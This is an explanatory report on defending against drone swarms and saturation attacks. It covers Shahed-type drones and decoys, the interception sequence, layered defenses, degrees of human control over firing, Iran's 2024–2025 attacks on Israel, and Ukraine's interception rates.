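# Defense against drone swarms and saturation attacks

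## What is a saturation attack, and how is a drone shot down?

A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defense can engage in the time it has. Even weapons that are easy to hit can succeed if they are cheap enough for the attacker to send so many that some get through while the defenders are busy with the rest. Since 2022 Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities and power plants in this way with one-way attack drones, small unmanned aircraft that fly to a target and explode on it. British Defence Intelligence (2025) estimated that Russia launched about 5,300 in October 2025, with peaks of 400 to 650 in a single night, and judged it almost certain that Russia intends to saturate Ukraine's air defenses. Iran has sent the same kind of drone against Israel and, in 2026, against the Gulf states.

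### The drone and its decoys

Most of these raids rely on the Shahed-136, which Iran unveiled in 2021 and which Russia now builds as the Geran-2. It is a triangular aircraft about 3.5 metres long, with a propeller driven by a 50-horsepower engine. A small rocket helps it take off from a container on a truck. *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists a speed of about 180 km/h, a range of 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres and a payload of 20 to 50 kilograms. Some Russian versions now carry around 90 kilograms.

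Estimates of the drone's price vary. CSIS gives $20,000 to $50,000, while Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, a Ukrainian analysis from the summer of 2026, gives $50,000 to $70,000. A British analyst who examined the parts of a captured drone in 2022 put the price closer to $80,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* attributes the range partly to often-quoted estimates from early in the war, before Russia had its own mass production and began simplifying the engine. Its own figure is $35,000, which it considers conservatively high. By any of these estimates, the drone costs a small fraction as much as a missile built to shoot down aircraft.

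The original Shahed flies a preset route. A crew loads the coordinates before launch, and the drone follows them by satellite navigation, with an inertial unit (a sensor that measures the drone's own motion) to hold it near the route if jamming cuts the satellite signal. It sends nothing back, and nobody can redirect it. Russia has been adding communication links. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces them from a mobile-phone modem taped to the outside of one drone in November 2023 to the radios that Gerans of every series carried by early 2026. An operator can now watch live video from a drone and steer it to a new target. Russia has also added jet-powered models two to three times as fast, which made up 52 of the 77 drones in one wave (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*).

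Decoys fly with the attack drones. They are cheaper drones that draw fire and confuse the defense. The Gerbera, a common type, has a styrofoam and plywood airframe and a reported range of up to 600 kilometres, according to OSMP, an online catalogue of munitions. Another, the Parodiya, carries no warhead but has a Luneburg lens, a ball that bends radar waves and sends them back to their source. This gives the small drone an echo like a Geran's, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026). A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman told the Associated Press for its November 2024 investigation, *Operation False Target*, that to the defenders every drone is "just a point on the radar". Even crews that could identify the decoys could not safely ignore them all, because some carry a few kilograms of explosive and others carry a camera that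 reveals the position of the air defenses.

At the time of that investigation, decoys were more than half of what Russia launched. The share has since settled nearer 40 percent. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 3,065 strike drones among 5,131 launches that month. Frontliner prices a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000. If Russia adds 40 of them to 60 Gerans at $35,000 each, the defenders face two-thirds more targets and Russia pays about 5 percent more.

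### Massed raids and swarms

Journalists and soldiers often call any large group of drones a swarm. In the stricter sense, the drones in a swarm communicate and coordinate with one another in flight. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reports a definition that experts use: at least three drones acting autonomously as a group. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told the site that when such a swarm meets air defenses, it might send a few drones forward to draw fire, then send the others through the gap, all without a person involved.

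The raids so far have been massed raids, in which people plan the routes and timing and launch many drones together. The closest thing to an exception is Ukrainian units' use of coordinating software in more than 100 attacks by late 2025, each with three to eight drones, against Russian positions at the front.

Russia's new radios let the Geran drones that carry them pass signals to one another, so a command can travel from drone to drone deep into Ukraine and take another path if the defenders shoot down a link. A person still gives the commands, so a raid of this kind is better described as a networked massed raid than as a swarm. Drones on preset routes cannot react to the defense, and drones under remote control can react only as fast as their operators. Success against either in Ukraine is therefore weak evidence of how the same defense would do against a group that adapts by itself.

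### One interception, step by step

Suppose one Shahed is flying toward a power station at night. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for ordinary ground units, lists four steps for the defenders: detect, identify, decide and engage. They also track the drone during this sequence. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) adds a last step, checking the result.

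Radar is the main means of detecting drones, but most air-defense radars were designed to find fast aircraft at height, and a Shahed is small, slow and often low. The curve of the earth also limits detection. A radar on a 20-metre mast cannot pick up a drone flying at 30 metres until it is about 40 kilometres away, which leaves about thirteen minutes before it arrives. Many radars have a much shorter range. At the American bases in the Middle East that Pettyjohn and Campbell studied, most had a range of four miles, or about two minutes of a Shahed's flight. Ukraine fills gaps with microphones on mobile-phone towers that pick up the sound of the engine. Receivers that search for a pilot's radio signal cannot detect a drone on a preset route, because there is no such signal. People also watch the sky, and the Army manual includes instructions for soldiers on how to scan it.

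Software then combines successive detections into a track, which gives one object's position, height, speed and heading. The operator has to decide which tracks are real. The older radars at those American bases showed dozens of false ones.

The next step is identification, which usually means deciding whether the object is hostile. The Army has two methods for this. Positive identification relies on the object's features, such as its shape on camera or its electronic signature. Procedural identification relies on its behavior, such as whether it is heading for the base at the height and speed of an attack drone, in an area where no friendly aircraft should be. The Army prefers positive identification, but it is slow. American soldiers who waited for a camera image found that they would, as one put it, "see it all the way to the crash", so their brigade switched to procedural identification.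 Software can help by comparing a track with a library of known drones. Decoys work because neither method can tell them from Shaheds.

The Army manual then splits the step it calls "decide" into two decisions, whether to engage and with what weapon. Whoever holds engagement authority gives the approval to engage. A commander can delegate that authority to junior soldiers, which is faster but raises the risk of shooting down a friendly drone. The choice of weapon depends on distance, what lies under the flight path and which missiles the commander wants to save for worse threats. Command software can identify the launchers able to reach the drone in time and propose one, so in practice an officer may approve the target and weapon together.

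Crews at the American bases did everything from detection to launch by hand, one drone at a time, and had between 30 seconds and two minutes to do it. Firing alone could take as many as 14 menus and clicks on software from the 1990s.

Guidance depends on the weapon. A missile steers itself or is guided by a radar on the ground. A gun crew aims with a rangefinder or a radar and often fires shells that burst when they pass close to the target. An interceptor drone is a small, fast drone that destroys the attacker by ramming it or exploding beside it. Its pilot steers by video, and on some models software takes over for the last seconds, which is called terminal guidance.

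Finally, somebody has to check whether the drone was shot down. The track may disappear, or a camera may show wreckage. If the Shahed is still coming, the crew must start again with the drone closer to the power station. Ukrainian crews often learn only from the wreckage whether they shot at a decoy.

One drone gives a good crew little trouble, and the difficulty begins when the sequence has to run for many at once. If the drones are within reach for a time *T*, one crew needs a time *t* for each of them, and there are *c* crews, the defense can handle about

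*N* = *c* × *T* / *t*

drones. With the thirteen minutes above and two minutes per drone, one crew manages six. At 30 seconds per drone it manages 26. A hundred drones at two minutes each would take about 17 crews, all of them in the right place. The sum flatters the attacker in one respect, because a night's drones arrive over hours and spread across a large country. Russian planners work against that by timing drones and missiles to reach a single city together, according to Frontliner.

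### The layers

No weapon works well at every distance, so defenders combine several in a layered defense. The ranges here are rough, and all the long ones are shorter against low-flying drones.

- **Fighter aircraft** can meet drones hundreds of miles from the target with missiles, rockets or guns, if commanders do not need them elsewhere.
- **Long-range missiles** also reach hundreds of miles at best, far less against a drone below the radar's horizon.
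- **Short-range missiles** reach from a few kilometres, for those a soldier fires from the shoulder, to a few tens.
- **Guns** reach a few kilometres, with cheap and plentiful ammunition.
- **Interceptor drones** have a shorter reach than most missiles but can circle in the air ahead of an attack.
- **Jamming** works mostly at short range, on the drone's radio link or its satellite navigation.
- **Lasers** are short-range, and each burns one drone at a time.
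- **High-power microwaves** reach a few kilometres and can disable the electronics of many drones at once.

If each of three defensive layers stopped 70 percent of the drones that reached it, 2.7 percent would get past all three, or about 14 out of 500. This calculation assumes that each layer performs as well against 500 drones as against five. A saturation attack tries to make that assumption false by sending so many drones that the outer layers run out of time or ammunition and far more reach the inner ones.

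Jamming avoids part of this problem because it doesn't use up interceptors. A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming neutralizes nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks. Russia has responded with better antennas. An antenna with four elements can cancel interference from three directions, and one with eight can cancel it from seven. According to CSIS, the Geran's antenna went from four elements in 2023 to sixteen in 2025. The drones that militias flew at the American bases used inertial navigation and were immune to jamming.

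Microwave weapons look most promising against large numbers of drones. In an August 2025 test, an American system called Leonidas brought down 49 small quadcopters together. But a Shahed weighs 200 kilograms, and Pettyjohn and Campbell credit microwaves with stopping swarms only of drones in the U.S. military's two lightest weight groups, which go up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms). They also warn against relying on microwaves alone, because a drone that survives them is already too close for other defenses to stop.

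### Three degrees of human control

People call almost any part of this sequence "autonomous", including radars that build their own tracks and interceptors that steer themselves. Control over force depends on the decision to fire, which can be arranged in three ways. The example of the Shahed approaching the power station can show how they differ.

Under human approval, an officer sees the track, judges it hostile and approves the shot before anything launches. Software may find the drone and steer the interceptor, but the engagement still counts as human-approved because a person decided that this particular object may be fired on.

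Under human supervision, the system selects the track and launches on its own, while the officer watches and can stop it. If the officer does nothing, the system destroys the Shahed. The safeguard is therefore the officer's attention, which becomes less reliable as the time to intervene gets shorter.

In an autonomous engagement, the system selects the Shahed and fires on it with no human decision about that drone. People have already switched the system on, perhaps hours earlier, and set the area it covers and the size and speed of the objects it can attack. Some existing weapons can switch between these arrangements, so the label describes the engagement rather than the weapon.

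Standing orders called weapons control statuses set when air defenders may fire. Under "weapons hold", American units fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at drones they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any drone they have not identified as friendly. These orders do not determine whether a person or a machine chooses the targets, so a soldier under "weapons free" still chooses each one, and a fully autonomous gun could operate under "weapons tight".

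When hundreds of drones arrive, a defense could fail first at detection, if the radars find low drones too late, or at approval, if one officer has to approve two hundred shots. It could also run out of pilots or interceptors. The case for letting machines fire on their own depends on which of these limits comes first. Removing officers from the sequence would save targets that are now being lost if they cannot approve shots fast enough, but it would not stop any more drones if the launchers are empty.

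## How was Iran's attack on Israel stopped in April 2024?

On the night of 13–14 April 2024, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first direct attack on the country from Iranian soil. No drone reached Israel, but roughly ten ballistic missiles did. As far as published accounts show, people made the firing decisions all night. Fighter crews hunted the drones over neighboring countries, and officers at consoles approved the launches against ballistic missiles. Human approval worked against a saturation attack that night, but the crews had hours to shoot at the drones and their commanders had days to prepare.

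### What Iran launched

Iran was retaliating for an Israeli air strike on 1 April that killed seven Revolutionary Guards officers in Damascus. The United States Institute of Peace reported that Iran launched 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles, in line with the Israeli military's count. Peter Mitchell, who teaches at West Point, put the numbers at about 185 drones, 36 cruise missiles and 110 ballistic missiles in an article for the Modern War Institute that week.

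The Israeli count has better support. Hannah and Cicurel, who had a year to compare reports and interview officials for *Forged Under Fire* (2025), arrived at about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 110 to 130 ballistic missiles. They wrote for JINSA, a Washington institute that advocates closer American and Israeli defense ties, so their praise of the coalition calls for some caution. The two totals differ by only about a dozen weapons. Much larger totals, such as the 550 objects that Moshe Patel, head of Israel's missile defense agency, mentioned in CSIS's *Israel’s Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* (2024), include what Hezbollah and Iran's other allies fired the same night.

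Iran launched its slowest weapons first so that they would all arrive together. The drones took five to eight hours. Iran fired the cruise missiles several hours later, and they took one to two and a half hours. The ballistic missiles went last and took about 12 minutes to reach Israeli airspace. At one point more than 100 of them were in the air, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Iran's Attacks* (2024).

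Russia had been attacking Ukraine with the same kind of mixture. According to Carter and Kagan (2024), in *Iran’s Attempt to Hit Israel with a Russian-Style Strike Package Failed...for Now*, Ukraine had recently been stopping about 46 percent of all missiles in large strikes, and only about 16 percent of the ballistic ones. They think Iran expected Israel to do better than that, but not to stop more than 90 percent.

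### Fighters against the drones

American officers coordinated the air battle from an operations center in Qatar, using radar data that Qatar and Saudi Arabia had agreed to share. Fighters from Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Jordan engaged the drones and cruise missiles over Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Jordan let Israeli jets into its airspace. Hannah and Cicurel's sources say Saudi pilots also shot down at least two drones, though Saudi Arabia has denied direct involvement.

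The Israeli military said that none of the drones crossed the border, Axios reported in *How Israel's high-tech defenses beat back Iran's drone and missile barrage*. Fetter and Wright (2025), two academics who are skeptical of missile defense, agreed in a later review, *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, that aircraft shot down essentially all of them.

Distance explains most of this, because it gave the defenders time. A Shahed that covers 1,000 kilometres at 180 km/h is in the air for five and a half hours, while the crew defending the power station in the earlier example had thirteen minutes. At two minutes per drone, one crew would have time to engage about 165 drones. But the F-15E, the American jet that shot down many of the drones, carries eight air-to-air missiles, so no fighter crew could engage that many.

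American F-15 crews ran out of missiles during the attack. Lt. Col. Curtis Culver, one of the pilots, thought his jets had used theirs up in "20 minutes maybe", according to an interview summarized in Daily Alert's *American Fighter Pilots Describe Taking Down Iranian Drones in Total Darkness* (2024). The crews then had to land, rearm and take off again while debris from interceptions fell on the runways. Some landed with a missile that had failed to launch still attached. One airman kept refueling a jet, beside a full fuel truck, as weapons exploded over the base.

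Maj. Benjamin Coffey and Capt. Lacie Hester had run out of missiles in their F-15E when they found another drone. They had orders to use any weapon available, according to The War Zone's *F-15E Pilot Recounts Having To Switch To Guns After Missiles Ran Dry*, so they slowed down, dropped low in the dark and fired the jet's gun at the drone, which they could barely see, but missed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How F-15s Tried to Take Down Iranian Drones with Laser-Guided Bombs* (2025) describes other crews trying to hit drones with bombs made for ground targets. A squadron commander told interviewers that crews "hadn't started practising on a large scale yet" for such an attack, according to DroneXL (2024).

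In these accounts, the crews' difficulties were empty missile racks, darkness and the time it took to rearm. Coffey and Hester's orders suggest that commanders had given permission to fire before the crews met the drones. Each crew still found its own target and decided to shoot at it. A machine that could fire without human approval would have run out of missiles just as fast in this part of the battle.

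Accounts differ on whether American or Israeli forces shot down the most weapons. A White House military official said American aircraft destroyed more than 70 drones. *Defense of Israel Activities Update* (2024), from CENTCOM, the U.S. command for the Middle East, counted more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles destroyed by American forces, including seven drones on the ground in Yemen. The next day, The Intercept's *U.S., Not Israel, Shot Down Most Iran Drones and Missiles* (2024) reported that American forces had shot down more weapons than Israel's. Later estimates give Israel the larger share. Hannah and Cicurel credit Israeli aircraft with about half of the 200 drones and cruise missiles, and Israel also stopped several dozen ballistic missiles, far more than the Americans did. Still, without its partners Israel would have had to deal with perhaps 100 more drones and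 cruise missiles.

### Who approved the launches against ballistic missiles

Fighters can't stop ballistic missiles, which fall from space at several times the speed of sound. Arrow, an Israeli system with two kinds of interceptor, made most of the ballistic missile interceptions. Arrow 3 hits a missile above the atmosphere, and Arrow 2 explodes near it lower down. Two American destroyers in the Mediterranean stopped between four and six missiles, and an American Patriot battery in northern Iraq stopped one. Israel's medium-range system, David's Sling, reportedly hit another. Iron Dome, the best known Israeli system, is for rockets and other short-range weapons and cannot intercept ballistic missiles. Israel probably used it against the rockets that Hezbollah fired at the Golan Heights.

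An Arrow launch begins with a warning from radars or satellites. A missile from Iran can arrive within ten minutes, and in that time the crew has to work out where it is heading, whether to engage it and with which interceptor. Software recommends a response. Patel told his CSIS interviewer that operators approve the recommendation or intervene, and that "in a lot of cases" they changed it and got a better result. He did not say whether they changed the target, the interceptor or the timing.

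Ohana (2025) visited the crews for *The IDF Soldiers Operating the Arrow Air Defense System* and reported that one person ultimately decides when to press the button. One of the officers with that job, a 21-year-old lieutenant, said that they have "just seconds to make challenging decisions". Dozens of people, including senior commanders, crowded into the interception center on the night of the April attack. Arrow battalion commander Lt. Col. Eyal Frankel complained that people think the system is purely technological and don't realize how much depends on human input.

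The other systems worked in a similar way. In 2017 the Israeli news site Ynet interviewed soldiers who had approved recent launches and described the job as approving Iron Dome, Patriot or Arrow launches with only seconds to decide. Iron Dome's software predicts where a rocket will land, so crews can ignore rockets heading for open ground.

Strictly speaking, humans approved these launches, but they were approving a machine's proposal under time pressure, and the evidence for how much judgment they used comes from officials and soldiers describing their own work. Fetter and Wright note that neither government has said how many missiles its forces engaged or how many interceptors they fired, so outsiders cannot tell how many launches each officer approved that night or how often an officer overruled the software.

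A rough calculation suggests that the pace of incoming missiles was manageable. Hannah and Cicurel estimate that 55 to 65 ballistic missiles actually threatened Israel, and Patel described the attack as lasting 20 minutes. That averages about one missile every 20 seconds, shared among several Israeli crews and two American ships. The missiles would have come in bunches, so some officers must have had a few minutes that were much harder than average.

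The choice of interceptor matters too. In March 2026 a ballistic missile killed nine people in a building in Beit Shemesh. Israeli crews had fired several interceptors at the missile, but none was an Arrow. Officials told Ynet (2026) that an Arrow would have had a significantly better chance of stopping it.

### What the 99 percent figure hides

On 14 April the Israeli military's spokesman announced that the defenders had intercepted 99 percent of the threat. American officials repeated the number the same day. The figure combines weapons that are easy to shoot down with ones that are hard, and it probably counts missiles that crashed on their own as interceptions.

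American officials told reporters that about half of Iran's ballistic missiles failed at launch, failed in flight or crashed short of Israel. If so, Fetter and Wright reason, between 50 and 70 remained for the defenders to stop. They count nine or ten hits. The interception rate is then between

1 − 10/50 = 80 percent and 1 − 9/70 = 87 percent.

A former head of the Arrow program gave nearly the same figure, about 86 percent, in an interview that Calcalist's *Star Wars became reality* reports.

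The failure rate is the weak point in this estimate because it comes from a few anonymous officials. If only 10 percent of 120 missiles had failed, the defenders would have faced 108 and, with ten of them hitting, stopped 91 percent. Even if none of 130 missiles had failed and only four had got through, the interception rate would be 97 percent. No reading of the evidence supports a rate of 99 percent for the ballistic missiles.

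The official figure makes sense only as a share of all the weapons that Iran and its allies fired. The Israeli military counted about 350 and acknowledged four hits, all at the Nevatim air base in the south, which is about 1.1 percent of the total.

Missiles probably hit Ramon, another base in the Negev desert, as well as Nevatim. The evidence for Nevatim is much stronger, since the Israeli military itself reported the hits there and nearly every later account repeats them. Mitchell, writing within days, said the only substantive impacts seemed to be at Ramon. Fetter and Wright, using press reports, put four or five missiles at Nevatim, four at Ramon and one near a radar site in the north. Hannah and Cicurel are more cautious about Ramon and give a total between four and nine. Most of the difference between the Israeli count and the independent ones therefore comes from how many hits each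 includes at Ramon.

The attack did little damage. One missile cratered a runway at Nevatim, and falling debris badly injured a young Bedouin girl. Fetter and Wright attribute the limited damage less to the interceptors than to the missiles, which carried conventional explosives and tended to miss their targets by about a kilometre.

### Twelve days of warning

In the twelve days after the Damascus strike, Iran's leaders publicly promised to respond. Accounts differ on whether they also gave private notice. Iran's foreign minister claimed that his government had given neighboring countries 72 hours' notice, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iranian officials gave Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states the outline and timing two days before. A senior American official flatly denied this on the White House call.

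Either way, the defenders had plenty of time to prepare. The same official described ten days in which the United States moved ships and fighter squadrons into place, obtained access to airspace and agreed with its partners on who would shoot at what. Israeli crews practiced different scenarios in every shift. Patel said that slides from an exercise a few weeks earlier looked very much like the real attack. A US liaison officer sat in the Arrow control room, according to *Israel ‘worked closely with Pentagon’ to repel Iranian attack* (Williams, 2024).

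Some observers concluded that the attack was a show, because Iran gave up surprise, aimed mostly at remote military bases and announced as its last missiles flew that it considered the matter closed. Fabian Hinz, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, disagreed, calling it "a major attempt to overcome Israeli defenses" in ABC News' *As Iran threatens Israel, the danger of Tehran's long-vaunted missile program*. The size of the attack supports his view, since American officials said it was at the high end of what they had expected. Iran could have wanted both to get missiles through to the air bases and to avoid a war afterward, though a government that wanted above all to do damage would not have waited twelve days.

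### Could anyone else do it?

Mitchell thought the night proved integrated air defenses can cope with saturation attacks, "at least under certain conditions", but that few countries could recreate those conditions. Israel had prepared for this kind of attack for twenty years. The drones had to fly for most of a night over territory where Israeli, Jordanian and American aircraft could attack them freely, so the drones never used up the interceptors on the ground. The United States was paying for much of the system and replacing the missiles. Mitchell expected the night to cost more than $1.5 billion.

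Fetter and Wright also point to Israel's small size. Its populated area is about as big as Delaware, so Arrow 2 batteries at two or three sites can cover all of it. Ukraine is thirty times the size of Israel. Hannah and Cicurel, who draw much more optimistic lessons from the attack, concede that Israel was probably the best case because it is so far from Iran. The Gulf states that Iran struck in 2026 are much closer to Iran.

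These arguments are strongest for the drones. Without the depth of friendly or undefended airspace, a defender has to do in minutes what the fighters did over several hours. Patel, asked whether Israel's ground-based defenses would have done as well without Jordan's airspace, said that they would have met their specifications, but that the coalition did much better than the specifications required.

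### October 2024 and June 2025

Iran attacked again on 1 October 2024, this time without drones. It fired about 200 ballistic missiles, mostly newer solid-fuel ones. Sam Lair, an analyst who counted launches and failures in videos, found in Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* that only about 10 percent failed. The defenders had minutes to respond, compared with hours in April, and the fighter jets that had done so well against drones could do little.

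Many more missiles got through, about 35 by Hannah and Cicurel's estimate and about 45 by Lair's count in Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*. The interception rate around Tel Aviv stayed high, at no more than 80 to 86 percent by Fetter and Wright's estimate. Lair estimates a rate of about 65 percent at Nevatim, where at least 32 missiles landed.

There are two explanations for why missiles hit Nevatim air base. Hannah and Cicurel report that Israel moved aircraft away from remote air bases and chose to let missiles fall there, because repairs would cost less than the interceptors. Lair thinks the volume of fire may also have overwhelmed the battle-management system or emptied the launchers at Nevatim. He estimates that American and Israeli crews fired 30 long-range interceptors in the first phase and stopped at most 15 missiles, probably using two interceptors for each. Israel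 was short of interceptors, and people decided where to use them. Neither explanation involves slow approval by officers.

Firing interceptors in pairs uses up the stock twice as fast as firing one at each missile. If each interceptor hits with probability *p*, two of them stop a missile with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². Fetter and Wright's overall rate of 80 to 85 percent would then mean that a single interceptor succeeds only 55 to 60 percent of the time. If crews fired only one at each missile, a single interceptor succeeds 80 to 85 percent of the time.

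The twelve-day war of June 2025 tested the stock. *Shielded by Fire* (JINSA, 2025) reports that Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and that the vast majority did no damage. In the first days the rate was higher than in either 2024 attack. Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 20 of the first 250 to 300 missiles got through, the Indiana radio station WWBL reported. The Israeli military said that five of the next 20 did. By these two counts, 8 or 9 percent of the missiles got through.

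Israel's air force had been destroying Iran's best air defenses since April 2024, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), and in June 2025 it also bombed missile bases and launchers before they could fire. The better result may therefore be partly due to smaller salvos. Iran also sent more than 100 drones in the first three days, which the Israeli military said it intercepted. Like the drones of April 2024, they had to cross some 1,000 kilometres of other countries first. But interceptors for ballistic missiles ran low, and JINSA reports a significant drawdown of both the Israeli and the American stockpiles.

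## How many Shahed-type drones has Ukraine stopped?

Since spring 2025 Ukraine has reported stopping between 80 and 92 percent of Russia's long-range drones in most months. It has done so without the allied air forces and neighboring airspace that helped Israel in April 2024, and against raids that come almost every night. The rate fell to 80 percent in October 2025, but by May 2026 it had recovered to its best level in more than a year, despite a record number of launches. It fell again in summer 2026, when Russia switched to jet-powered drones, whose speed has given the defenders more trouble than the number of drones has.

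### From 300 drones a month to 7,500

Russia began launching Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in autumn 2022. At first it sent fewer than 300 a month, most of them imported from Iran, and fewer than one in ten hit a target, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025). Launches climbed steeply from the summer of 2024. The number the Ukrainian Air Force reported each month rose from about 400 to 700, then to 1,300, 2,000 and 2,500, said Kyle Glen, who monitors the campaign at the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, in the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026).

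Data analyst Marcus Welsch has kept a database of Russian air strikes since that first autumn and publishes monthly figures in the *Ukraine Air War Monitor*. The Monitor counted 13,300 long-range drones in 2024 and more than four times as many in 2025, the trade site Unmanned Airspace reports. The interception rate fell from 98 percent in February 2025 to 80 percent in October, which Kyiv Dialogue, the Monitor's publisher, calls the worst since the beginning of 2024.

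In Anokhin's table for 2025, launches peaked in July at 6,297, and Ukraine stopped 89 percent of them. In October Russia launched 1,000 fewer, but Ukraine stopped only 81 percent, so the number of launches alone does not explain the fall. Anokhin still thinks constant mass launches matter most, because they wear down the defenses. He also cites the drones' new antennas and radio links, and frequent strikes near the border or the front, where defenders have less time. These changes fit the timing better, though months of heavy raids may also have used up ammunition that crews needed in October.

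Ukraine's interception rate recovered over the winter, from 84 percent in November, according to *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* (Kyiv Dialogue), to 87 percent in February, according to *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* (Welsch, 2026). By February, interceptor drones were making about a third of the interceptions. Their crews flew nearly 55 percent more sorties in March than in February, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Hackers also spent six months inside the accounts and control systems of Russian drone pilots, where they found flight routes that helped improve the defense.

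In May 2026 Russia launched 7,503 drones, the most in any month of the war, and Ukraine stopped 91.5 percent of them (Welsch 2026, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*). Russia then launched fewer drones, but more of them were jet-powered. The share Ukraine stopped fell to 90.1 percent in June (Welsch 2026, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*) and 86.8 percent in July (Welsch 2026, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*).

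The autumn figures come from other sources and differ slightly in what they count. For October, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) counts attack drones but not decoys. For November, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) adds up the Air Force's reports for nights only.

| Month | Launched | Stopped | Not stopped | Source |
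|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3,904 | 97% | 102 | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | 1,077 | Kyiv Dialogue, Welsch |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 87% | 658 | Welsch |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 | Welsch |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 | Welsch |
| October 2026 (no decoys) | 6,473 | 75% | 1,614 | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| November 2026 (nights) | 6,421 | 82% | 1,137 | Owl Insight |

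The share of drones stopped varies much more from night to night than from month to month. In February 2026 the nightly rate ranged from 72 to 94 percent. On 28 November Ukraine reported stopping 141 of 162 drones, or 87 percent, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary.

### Who finds the drone and who fires

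Ukraine's armed forces credit these results to fighter jets and helicopters, surface-to-air missile units, mobile fire groups, drone operators and jamming units. They spread these defenses along the drones' routes as well as around the cities, so a drone flying to Kyiv passes several of them.

Thousands of microphones fill the gaps between Ukraine's radars. When several of them pick up the same engine, software works out the drone's position and heading. It combines these tracks with radar data and reports from observers. The resulting map, which soldiers call the air picture, appears on screens in command posts and on the crews' tablets.

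An officer at a command post watches the map and assigns each drone to a unit along its route. A mobile fire group, typically a few soldiers in a pickup truck with machine guns, a searchlight and a thermal sight, drives to a position ahead of the drone. The group needs the officer's clearance to shoot, because Ukrainian jets or interceptor drones may be flying in the same area. The soldiers then have to find the drone themselves, and their commander decides when to open fire. If the drone gets past them, the officer assigns it to the next unit.

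Software therefore supplies the track, and people decide which drone to shoot at and when, with one decision made at the command post and another beside the gun. Jamming doesn't require anyone to pick a target, because a jammer affects every drone within range.

Col. Yurii Ihnat, the Air Force's spokesman, told the Kyiv Independent that automated systems have begun to appear alongside the mobile groups. The government has told regional authorities to help pay for automated gun turrets, radars and interceptor drones. It is also adding people through a pilot program that lets private companies form their own air defense units. By May, 27 companies had joined, and some already worked with the Air Force around Kharkiv and Odesa.

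### Do larger raids get through more often?

In Ukraine, the largest raids have had the highest interception rates, although a saturation attack is supposed to lower the rate as the raid grows. During the biggest strikes of June and early July 2026, with more than 600 drones a night, Ukraine stopped 93 to 96 percent of the drones, compared with 90.1 percent for June as a whole. On the four February nights with around 400 drones, it stopped at least 89 percent each night.

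Anokhin found the same pattern in 2025. In some large raids only about 5 percent of the drones hit anything, but the share reached 40 to 50 percent in attacks of 100 to 200 drones a day.

Large raids contain a higher proportion of decoys, which rarely hit anything. The largest also go mainly to Kyiv, the best defended city, while small raids often strike towns near the border after a short flight. These differences could explain why the rate is higher in large raids. A fair test would compare large and small raids on the same city with the same mix of drones. Still, if officers had fallen behind in approving shots on the busiest nights, the rate on those nights should have dropped, and it did not.

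Drones also arrive in tight groups. Welsch writes that waves of up to 50 within 30 seconds are not uncommon over the Black Sea. Defenders with thirteen minutes of radar warning who need two minutes per drone, as in the power station example, would need eight crews for a group of 50, which is a lot for one stretch of coast but not impossible. Each crew would also have to be able to reach its drones throughout those thirteen minutes.

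Adding missiles has made Russia's large raids more effective. Anokhin thinks the drones in these raids are mainly there to exhaust the air defenses so that the missiles get through. On 2 July 2026 Ukraine stopped at least 93 percent of the drones and 95 percent of the cruise missiles, but only 17 percent of the ballistic missiles, and 30 people died in Kyiv. Four nights later it stopped none of the ballistic missiles. Welsch attributes this to a shortage of Patriot interceptors. Crews save these for ballistic missiles, so cheap drones may not be the cause.

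### The jet-powered models

Russia's jet-powered Shaheds are the Geran-3, Geran-4 and Geran-5. The Geran-4 can reach 500 km/h and the Geran-5 can reach 600 km/h, compared with about 185 km/h for the propeller-driven Geran-2. The Geran-4 can also fly much higher than earlier models, and its software can keep tracking a target if the operator loses the link during the final approach.

Ukrainian crews have less than half as much time to stop a jet-powered drone as a slower one. If a machine gun can reach three kilometres and the drone flies straight over it, the drone is within reach for almost two minutes at 185 km/h but only 43 seconds at 500 km/h. If the group of 50 drones over the sea were jets flying at 500 km/h, radar would have them in view for less than five minutes instead of thirteen, and the defenders would need 21 crews. A typical interceptor drone is also slower than the jet, so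 it can only hit one that comes toward it.

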